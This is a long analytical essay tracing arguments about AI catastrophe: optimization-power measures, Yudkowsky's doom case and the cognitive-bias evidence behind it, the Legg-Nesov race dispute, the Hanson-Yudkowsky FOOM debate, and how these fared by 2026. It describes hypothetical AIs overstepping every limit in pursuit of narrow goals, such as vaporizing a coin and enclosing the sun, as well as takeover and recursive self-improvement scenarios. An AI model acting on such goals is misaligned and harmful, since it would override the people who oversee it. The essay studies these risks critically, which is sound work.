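Claude Shannon's theory of communication had made the vague idea of information measurable in bits, and some researchers hoped to do the same for optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) replaced the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then means that an outcome at least this good would have happened a quarter of the time anyway. The fourth row of the card table uses this version.

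Ranks ignore how much better one outcome is than another, so the post also includes attempts to measure optimization using utilities. One attempt measured every utility from the worst possible outcome, but adding a terrible outcome that had no chance of happening could then make the score arbitrarily small. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, gave an answer in bits, but doubling every utility doubled the number of bits without changing the agent's behavior.

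Choosing the default distribution is also difficult. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Getting a taco is also much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution can reflect that. But the reader thought that finding the right default was nearly the whole problem, since it already requires knowing what makes some things hard to bring about. A follow-up that August, *Optimisation Measures*, reported evidence against the idea of a theory like Shannon's.

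### What the definition adds to the case for doom

Yudkowsky's argument didn't require a working measure of optimization power. He wrote in *Optimization* that if an AI hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, it doesn't help anyone that the AI was mechanical and "not really intelligent". The problems with wealth and passwords hardly matter here for the same reason, since people could lose control of the future to a machine with more money as well as to a smarter one.

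Under this definition, a mind pushes the world towards outcomes it ranks highly and keeps pushing when something gets in the way. Yudkowsky contrasted an asteroid with a tiger. An asteroid nudged off course stays off course, whereas a tiger follows when you dodge and waits when you climb a tree. People can still beat the tiger with poisoned meat, because it can't understand poison. If an AI could understand a wider range of things than people can, they would be in the tiger's position. The definition allows any ranking, so it applies equally well to a mind whose goals leave out most of what people value.

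Even a modest goal might not be safe. One commenter described an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time somebody flips it. The AI can exert at most about one bit of optimization power, yet it might vaporize the coin and then enclose the sun in solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that someone had tricked it and the coin still existed. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to danger, because the harm in this story comes from an agent that will do anything for a tiny increase in certainty.

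But a definition can't show that a real machine will be like this. The picture assumes that a capable AI has a fairly stable ranking, that the ranking covers the state of the world and not just the answer to the current question, and that it governs what the AI does in every domain. Deep Blue, for example, had a stable ranking, but only of chess positions.

### Do present models have a stable ranking?

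In *Utility Engineering*, published in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a utility function in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed models pairs of them and asked which they preferred. They then tried to find a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. The utilities fit the answers of more capable models better, and those models' choices rarely formed cycles like the one among the genes. These models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. No developer would have chosen certain of the rankings. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

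Answering questions about outcomes is not the same as steering towards them, however, and the answers may depend on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, also from 2025, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent values shifted with small changes in the format of the questions. When they let the model call two options equal, much of the favouritism between countries went away. Forcing a model to choose between options it treats alike will always produce some ranking, and even a consistent ranking can have little influence on anything else the model does.

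In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues studied the mistakes that AI models make. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. A model with the wrong goal should mostly show bias. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, and found that it rose the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

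The result is a real problem for the view that greater ability must bring a single-minded goal, but incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has 15 units of bias and 5 of variance, and a large one has 1 unit of bias and 3 of variance. Incoherence has risen from 25 to 75 percent, although the large model hits its target far more reliably. A model that competently pursued a bad goal could also make few errors at the tasks people set it.

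Within a single task, today's agents already fit Yudkowsky's description fairly well. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests will try one repair after another, and an observer can often predict that the tests will pass without being able to predict any of the edits. But the target usually comes from the instructions. The same model, given the opposite job in another conversation, will generally steer the other way, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed ranking of outcomes. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found gives some reason to expect more consistent preferences in more capable models. It is much weaker evidence that those preferences will override the assigned task. The case for near-certain doom requires either that they do or that the tasks themselves are dangerous when pursued hard enough.

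## 2006 to October 2008: The claim that people reason too poorly for a single attempt

Even if few goals are safe and examples convey them badly, as the arguments so far claim, careful builders might still find a safe goal and get it into a machine. Yudkowsky doubted that people were careful enough to do this on the first attempt, and he thought there would be no second one. He began setting out the psychological evidence before Overcoming Bias opened, in a chapter for a book on global catastrophes co-edited by Bostrom and published in 2008.

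In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky guesses that anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do it by mistake, since hardly anybody wants to. He imagines Substance P, an explosive that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. In his example, a famous expert thinks setting it off would take about 4,000 terawatts, is 99 percent sure that it would take more than 500, and calls 10 terawatts impossible. Experts also gave a best guess before setting limits in a well-known 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. But people who have just named a best guess adjust too little from it when they set limits, so the limits are too narrow.

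### Five ways to misjudge a catastrophe

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether an English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter, because words that start with R are easier to recall, but R is more common as the third letter. In a 1978 study of risk, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study of two newspapers found that the errors closely tracked which deaths the papers reported. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember one happening.

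Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were. In one experiment, five groups of students read about a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas. The researchers told four of the groups how it had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told the fifth group nothing about the outcome. The students then estimated what probability they would have given to each of the four outcomes. Each group that had been told an outcome gave it a much higher probability than the other groups did.

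Another experiment concerned a city that hadn't hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Of the people given only the information the city had, 76 percent thought a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent. In a third group, who also knew about the flood but were told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent did. Yudkowsky concludes that people looking back on a disaster underestimate how much it would have taken to prevent it. To save the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about its seals.

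The forecasters who rated an invasion plus a diplomatic rupture as more probable than the rupture alone had committed the conjunction fallacy. The usual example is Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Of 88 undergraduates, 89 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but a second experiment ruled out that kind of misreading. Students bet on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and would win $25 if it came up. Of 125 students, 65 percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die.

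Yudkowsky was especially worried about detailed reassurances, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. If humanity's safety from some technology depends on seven things all going right, and each has an independent 90 percent chance, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent.

Scope neglect means caring roughly as much about a large problem as about a small one. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups' average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In a study of deaths from chlorinated water, making the risk 600 times larger only quadrupled what people would pay, from $3.78 to $15.23.

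The last of the five is overconfidence. In one experiment, people answered 1,000 numerical questions with ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the truth. About 20 of the correct answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Training reduced another group's misses only from 34 percent to 19 percent. Experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of being right. None of the ranges contained the true height.

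People were also too sure of themselves when they picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right:

| Odds they gave of being right | How often they should have been right | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert puts something at a million to one without statistics or a precise, well-tested model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. He doesn't expect high stakes to make people reason better. Offering people money usually fails to remove a bias, because they aren't making the mistake on purpose.

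### How well the experiments have held up

Hindsight bias is well documented. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (2016) calls it robust and cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced it in two standard designs at once. They also found that people who had judged with hindsight lowered their estimates again when told to judge with foresight, which is more encouraging than the drawbridge result. But the effect isn't universal. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people misremembered their expectations as closer to what had happened, but rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

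The dispute about Linda is mostly over what the answers mean. Tversky and Kahneman found an error rate of 85 percent even when they put the two statements side by side. But *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) argues that participants know little about Linda and may assume that the experimenters know more, so their choice needn't be a mistake. *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) suggests that people estimate probabilities by calling examples to mind, which would explain availability and some conjunction errors as side effects of a sensible method. These accounts explain little about the die experiment, where the students knew everything relevant and still chose the worse bet.

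For the other three biases, Yudkowsky mostly cites groups of similar studies, including a 1982 review of 34 experiments on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Agreement between different studies is weaker evidence than successful replications. His chapter also predates psychology's large efforts to replicate its famous results.

### Science can afford to be wrong

Biased people have nevertheless built a very successful science. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that science can recover from mistakes. A wrong theory wastes careers, but the next generation can drop it. In *My Wild and Reckless Youth* (2007), he writes that the traditional rules of science would have let him spend thirty years on a silly idea, as long as he tested it honestly and gave it up in the end. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science* (2008), a teacher in the future complains that the old scientists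 thought it acceptable to spend thirty years on a problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have a one-in-five chance of getting a new kind of machine right on each attempt and learn nothing from their failures. Ten attempts would give them about an 89 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 20 percent for a single attempt. A civilization that can retry could therefore have an impressive record and still be bad at getting things right the first time.

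Yudkowsky did think people could do better. *Faster Than Science* (2008) considers the roughly 4 billion equations that take 32 bits to write down, all equally likely at first. It takes about 29 bits of evidence to raise the right one to a probability of 10 percent, and only about 6 more to raise it to 90 percent. A scientist who proposes the right equation for testing has therefore already found most of the evidence needed to identify it. One commenter replied that nobody expects individual scientists to judge their own ideas well, because the community does that for them. A later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was. Rules like that make science slow but protect it from confident people who are wrong, and anyone who tries to go faster gives up some of that protection.

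In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that following neither the rules of science nor his own advice makes a person's reasoning safe. To make the point, he says he found a serious flaw in the essay's reasoning and left it in.

### Problems that don't match anyone's skill

The essays of autumn 2008 apply this to dangers that leave no chance to recover from a mistake. *Beyond the Reach of God* uses the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules are simple, but a large enough grid could contain a computer and, Yudkowsky thinks, a conscious being. Nothing in the rules would prevent that being from being tortured. He argues that our universe has no such protection either, and that even many atheists feel that certain things, such as human extinction, aren't allowed to happen. Real challenges, he writes,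 "are not calibrated to your skills", and a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death, however well he understood his situation.

The argument that nothing keeps problems within human ability shows that building a safe superintelligence might be far beyond anyone's ability. This removes a bad reason for confidence, but it gives no reason to expect failure. The claim that the task probably is beyond anyone's ability has to rest on the earlier essays on values and goals.

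In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted four days earlier, Yudkowsky argues that even the best project in the world can kill everyone, and so can one whose leaders had excellent arguments for taking the risk. He adds that people who don't understand a problem can't work out how dangerous their ignorance is. They say they don't know that their plan will fail, which he compares to asking how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery. His rule is to take only steps that you positively know to be safe. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, from the same week, he sets a higher standard. A builder should understand the problem so well that there is only one way to solve it.

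Some readers thought this would forbid everything. One commenter wrote that even the water wheel has some chance of leading to disaster, and that nobody can prove any powerful technology completely safe. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter, gave the rule a more reasonable meaning. He said that a plan known to have a 1 percent chance of success would satisfy the rule, and that people should use it if the alternative was almost certain doom. He objected to having no idea what the chance was.

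*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* complains that Yudkowsky's essays favour thought experiments over real ones, and that 100,000 people die of preventable causes every day while the community opposes work on AI that could help them. That is about 36 million deaths a year, or roughly half a percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now living than it would lose if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make AI.

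### Who starts an AI project

Two days before the essay on his folly, Yudkowsky published *Above-Average AI Scientists*, about the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. He pointed out that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project, and he had met a creationist who headed a funded one at a large corporation. He also thought the field attracted the wrong people, because the best AI researchers had realized how hard general intelligence was and moved to narrower problems, leaving AGI to people who hadn't realized this. He didn't think they were dangerous individually, but he thought a crowd of them sharing their partial successes might eventually produce an AI that none of them understood.

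His evidence was mostly his own impression of people at conferences, and the argument from selection applied to a tiny field that serious researchers avoided. He warned that the argument might stop applying if a breakthrough attracted stronger researchers, as deep learning's successes later did. These researchers could still be too careless, but that claim would need separate evidence.

### The argument in four steps

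Bostrom had already published the central idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote, so people must foresee such dangers and act before they occur. He added that institutions built to handle other risks might not work for these, and that our shared fear is probably badly calibrated to threats of this size. His list of existential risks included a badly programmed superintelligence.

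Together with Yudkowsky's essays, this gives an argument with four premises:

1. A serious mistake in building a superintelligence would kill everyone.
2. Nobody could therefore correct it and try again.
3. Ordinary science and engineering succeed largely because people can correct mistakes and try again.
4. The people doing the work are not careful enough to succeed without this.

If all four premises are true, there will probably be no second attempt. The psychology supports only the fourth. The first premise depends on the arguments about values and goals, and a reader of Yudkowsky's essay on his folly doubted it. The reader expected a range of outcomes, some better for humans than others, and thought that treating the problem as pass or fail could lead to reckless gambles. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that there are many ways to fail, most of which would leave everyone dead.

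Another reader wondered why the builders couldn't restore an earlier version of the AI if something went wrong. They could, as long as they were alive and still in control. The second premise therefore applies only to what Yudkowsky later called the first critical try. How much people could learn from weaker systems beforehand depends partly on how suddenly AI improves.

### From the laboratory to the institution

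Psychology experiments can't settle how well a careful laboratory would do. Their subjects usually answer alone and quickly, about something that doesn't matter much, while an institution can take years over a decision and pay people to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky himself notes that people who calculate from precise, well-tested models can be trusted to estimate tiny probabilities, since otherwise lotteries would go bankrupt.

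His chapter gives examples of institutions failing. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money. In 1998 the markets did something that was practically impossible according to its model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day.

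But anyone who collects examples of disasters will find mistakes behind them, and hindsight bias makes those mistakes look more obvious than they were. A fair test would also include successes, and Bostrom mentions a possible one. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right on the first and only attempt. Their problem was much better understood than that of giving an AI good goals, so their success is only modestly encouraging. Expert teams sometimes make terrible mistakes and sometimes get a dangerous thing right the first time, so these examples make the fourth premise plausible but not nearly certain.

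### The same biases can exaggerate a danger

The availability heuristic could make the danger from AI seem smaller than it is, because nobody remembers a human extinction, or larger, because many people remember the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky complains about journalists who cite those films as if they were evidence. Vivid details may also make an account of how an AI would kill everyone seem more probable.

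He argues that extinction is different because it could happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. That is fair for extinction in general. Whether it applies to AI depends on how you divide up the problem. Success may need every part of the design to be right, so that any one error is fatal. But doom also needs several things to be true, including that people build a superintelligence, that it has bad goals and that nobody can stop it. In *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, Yudkowsky advises beginners to avoid long chains of reasoning, and the case for doom is fairly long.

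Overconfidence is the most awkward of the five for anyone who is nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky tells readers to distrust experts who offer extreme odds without statistics or a well-tested model, and a forecast about a machine that nobody has built can't rest on either. The same advice applies to people who are nearly certain that AI is safe. The research on overconfidence supports worry about AI much better than it supports certainty about the outcome.

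Yudkowsky had made this mistake himself. He used to say there was a 90 percent chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, but by 2006 he called that claim "complete gibberish". When a reader asked in 2008 how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, he answered that "confidence is cheap, and so is doubt", and that people should look at what he did. His failures had led him to demand more of an idea before relying on it, and had so far kept him from writing any code. He answered well about his plans, but didn't say how likely his new beliefs were to be wrong.

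He had also warned readers against using this research to dismiss arguments they disliked. He thought any uncomfortable truth would resemble some known error, so he advised them to find the factual mistakes in an argument before diagnosing the person who made it. By that standard, citing these biases can't refute either the case for doom or the objections to it.

### Legg's objection: somebody else will build it first

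Shane Legg thought Yudkowsky's caution might be dangerous in practice. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that anyone who tries to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also expected a full solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for one would probably finish too late to affect the outcome. Most researchers he had talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts. He preferred a machine that will "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly will, so he wanted the first superintelligence to come from someone who had at least tried to make it safe.

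Nesov replied that there was no point in finishing first with a plan that doesn't work. He compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit secret key. Someone who knows 100 of the bits has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing the rest. Learning 10 more improves the odds about a thousandfold, to about one in a trillion, which is still useless. Yudkowsky added that safety can't be attached to a finished AI as a separate part, and that people have to stop thinking about their rivals before they can see how hard the problem is.

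Some invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose an AI built by a careless rival has a 1 percent chance of being safe:

| What the careful group does | Chance that it finishes first | Chance that its AI is safe | Chance that the first AI is safe, whoever builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a full solution | 5% | 90% | 5.45% |
| Hurries, and partial safety work helps a lot | 50% | 20% | 10.5% |
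| Hurries, and partial safety work hardly helps | 50% | 2% | 1.5% |

Legg is right in the second row and Nesov in the third. Which row applies depends on whether an incomplete solution gives partial safety or almost none, and a general argument about caution can't settle that. Nesov's key is the extreme case, and he defended it by citing the complexity of human values. If a machine with roughly good goals would be roughly safe, Legg's strategy looks better.

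Yudkowsky had another reason not to panic about rivals. He thought that people careless enough to rush ahead would waste years on vague ideas, and that anyone clever enough to succeed would probably see the danger and stop. He called this the last thread on which our doom hung. A later commenter objected that very intelligent people may be more willing to risk other people's lives, and that even those who aren't may work for institutions that push them to continue.

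Both sides of the exchange assumed that somebody would keep building AI. Journalists were already asking Yudkowsky whether the world needed laws to stop reckless AI projects, but he then thought it was too early to talk about regulation. He later concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Such a halt would answer Legg by ending the race, but it works only if everyone stops.

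## November and December 2008: Would AI progress be sudden?

A halt would be less urgent if AI improved slowly enough for people to learn from its mistakes. The argument that people get only one attempt assumes that one system goes from harmless to unbeatable before anyone can respond. If ability grows gradually across many competing projects, people will probably see weaker systems fail first, and no single system will be able to defeat all the others. Hanson made this objection in late 2008, in the first sustained criticism of Yudkowsky's premises.

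Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. In their posts, Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

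Yudkowsky called this event "AI go FOOM". He meant that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He wrote that most critics doubted it could happen so fast, but Hanson mainly doubted it would happen in one place.

### An optimizer that improves itself

Yudkowsky started from the history of optimization. Natural selection built human brains, and brains built science, but science hasn't yet redesigned the brain. Evolution has rarely changed how evolution works, though sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because the system making the improvements would itself keep getting better.

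He expected such an AI to advance in jumps, for several reasons. One development can set off a cascade of others, as farming produced surpluses that supported cities, specialists and writing. A single insight, such as calculus, can make a whole range of problems easy. A process can also feed its output back into itself in a cycle. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes an average of 0.9994 more, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes.

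Recursion is the special case in which the process improves its own design. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI uses the old method for its own memory, it can install the new one and do its next task better.

A toy comparison shows how much the feedback matters. Three systems start at ability level 1 and initially grow at 10 percent a year. The first runs out of easy improvements, so its growth rate falls to 5 percent by level 2. The second always grows at 10 percent. The third gets better at improving itself, so its growth rate rises to 20 percent by level 2. At level y, they improve at speeds of 0.1, 0.1y and 0.1y² levels a year, respectively.

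| Year | Growth rate falls with ability | Growth rate stays fixed | Growth rate rises with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

The system with the rising rate takes five years to double, then two and a half years to double again. Under the formula, its ability becomes infinite in year 10, so some physical limit would have to stop its growth before then. Yudkowsky didn't think any equation this simple could describe a real AI. He compared spending a bond's interest (the falling-rate column) with reinvesting it (the fixed-rate column) to explain why a new feedback loop should break old trends.

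Self-improvement can also stop. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and you can run it on itself. In Yudkowsky's example, this makes the compiler 20 percent faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but never passes 25 percent. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It won a war game championship without having played a human before, but then it ran out of useful changes to make to itself.

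Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall, as EURISKO did, or take off. Growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. He also saw little sign of diminishing returns in evolution, which took only a few million years and about a fourfold increase in brain size to get from something like a chimpanzee to a human.

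This argument leaves out growth that neither stalls nor takes off. In the toy comparison, the system with the falling rate grows this way despite diminishing returns, and many other growth laws behave similarly. Hanson thought the brain sizes were far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. He also imagined a start-up that studies many models of demand for its product, finds that they predict either slow or explosive growth, and concludes that it is a wonderful investment. Investors would rightly be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. The start-up's mistake resembles counting possible minds to predict which ones people will build.

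### Why the inventor of the mouse didn't take over the world

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out a plan in 1962 for using computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

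Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse isn't recursive enough. If Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 percent more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent, because the hard part of writing happens in the brain, where the computer can't help. And if a company produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive adds 0.5 percent to that progress. This argument explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also applies to an AI project that gets its chips and most of its ideas from outside, so it supports Hanson until an AI can replace the outsiders.

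Hanson based his own forecast on the history of growth. He counted perhaps four sudden jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, the next jump would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then take between a week and a month to double. He put the chance that the pattern wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half. This was a forecast of fast change, although *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as a gradual one, in which each invention helps people to make the next, as gears led to steam engines and then railways. Hanson's main point was that the change would be widely shared. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the human brain, but farmers and manufacturers could copy their neighbours,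 which kept the leaders' advantage fairly small.

Yudkowsky distrusted the growth pattern because the recent part of it came from human brains running at a constant speed. He argued that if minds that think a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, whatever the past pattern. Hanson replied that new theories are far too easy to invent. He preferred ideas that economists had tested for decades, and thought people should show that a theory works on familiar cases before applying it to the distant future.

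Yudkowsky then asked how the steady improvement of computer chips would have changed if computers had been able to do the researchers' work since 1970. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written in 1998. Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds faster than human ones, which was fair, since the model's familiar parts didn't cover the case in dispute. Yudkowsky's own theory hadn't passed a test either. In *3rd discussion*, a summary of a later conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction without allowing for how messy it would become in the real world. Ngo thinks this led him to expect a dramatic jump, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

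### Knowledge, design and trade

Lenat concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc to give a machine common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. If knowledge matters more than the program's design, a clever new design is less likely to put one project suddenly far ahead. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities, which work well only when people get a great many details right. Nobody therefore expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one so efficient that it conquers the world.

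Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no real knowledge, so he wouldn't have feared it even on a computer the size of a moon. He said you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

Hanson also asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others. Yudkowsky answered that two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms. Even two copies of one program that had separately learned about apples would need a special language to share the results. AI researchers in 2008 exchanged raw data but rarely exchanged what a program had learned from it, so he expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them.

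He added that people would be in trouble even if he was wrong about this. AIs that traded improvements could advance together, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. Humans would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. If this is right, the case for doom doesn't strictly depend on one AI suddenly pulling ahead of the others. Gradual progress would give people more warning, but they could still lose control.

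### Emulated brains

Hanson thought the first machine intelligence would probably be a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think and talk as that person would. He guessed this would take two to six decades. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and he didn't expect the leader to get much more than a year ahead. The leader would then need months or years to satisfy regulators and customers.

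Carl Shulman, who contributed two guest posts, thought the leader would have something better to do than sell emulations. It could copy its best engineers and set the copies to work on making emulation cheaper. In his model, the stock of knowledge s grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where h is the amount of computer hardware and e(s) is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, given what the project already knows. A project that had employed a few thousand people might, with a government's computers, suddenly have millions of researchers. The formula doesn't guarantee an explosion. With ten times the hardware, the same history happens ten times as fast, and whether progress speeds up or slows down along the way depends on how e changes with s. But a project that moves ten times as fast as its rivals has a very large lead.

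Hanson replied that using an emulation for research means giving up what it could earn elsewhere, and that rivals could invest in research too. Shulman answered that a dollar would buy the leader far more research than it would buy anyone else. James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post, argued that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that this would work only if lenders could count on repayment and the borrower could approach them without the government seizing its technology. He didn't think a government would leave such a technology in private hands. Miller worried that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to get it first.

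Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that expecting a total war helps cause one. Shulman then pointed out a problem with Hanson's own scenario. Competition would keep most emulations close to subsistence, and their owners would shut down millions of copies whenever a skill became obsolete. If emulations were obedient enough to accept this, a government could use equally obedient ones to take over the world. If they weren't, they would probably revolt and seize the owners' wealth. Hanson thought milder measures would be enough, such as replacing copies gradually or promising them a cheap retirement at slow speed. Shulman's reasoning about research applies to any AI that can do a researcher's job, since software is easy to copy whether or not it was copied from a brain.

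Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote about them again in 2014.

### The record up to 2026

By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, no AI had taken over the world, and the economy wasn't doubling every month. The record can therefore be used to test only what each view implied about the years before such events. Hanson's view implied that capable AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge and that several projects would stay close together in capability. Yudkowsky's implied that insights about design would matter most, that a capable AI could learn many different jobs, and that projects would find it hard to share what their systems had learned.

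Today's leading models learned from a vast amount of text, which supports Hanson's view that knowledge is important. But they learned from ordinary writing, while he had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc. He was also right that an AI able to do difficult human work would be general, since one model can now write software, translate and prove theorems.

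Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was, because surprisingly simple designs generalize well and improve quickly with more computing power. This supports his 2008 position less than it seems to, because if progress depends largely on computing power, a secret insight matters less and rivals with enough money can catch up. He accepts that AI could now pass human level in interesting ways without rewriting itself, and that it might stay short of superintelligence for a while.

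Hanson did better on competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available, and the best openly available Chinese models are some months behind. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs is still partly right, since developers can't simply move a skill from one large model to another with a different design. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that they also have little reason to join language models together, because the models have all learned from much the same text. But developers read each other's papers, and they can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which can spread what the stronger model has learned without anybody copying its internal workings.

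The pace of progress is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. In December 2008 he listed some scenarios that it ruled out. In one, an AI hardly modifies itself, but programmers push it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly with no explosion. Developers have spent years raising general models from poor to expert performance in many fields. But the models' abilities are still uneven, and he expected the real explosion to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, a stage that may be close.

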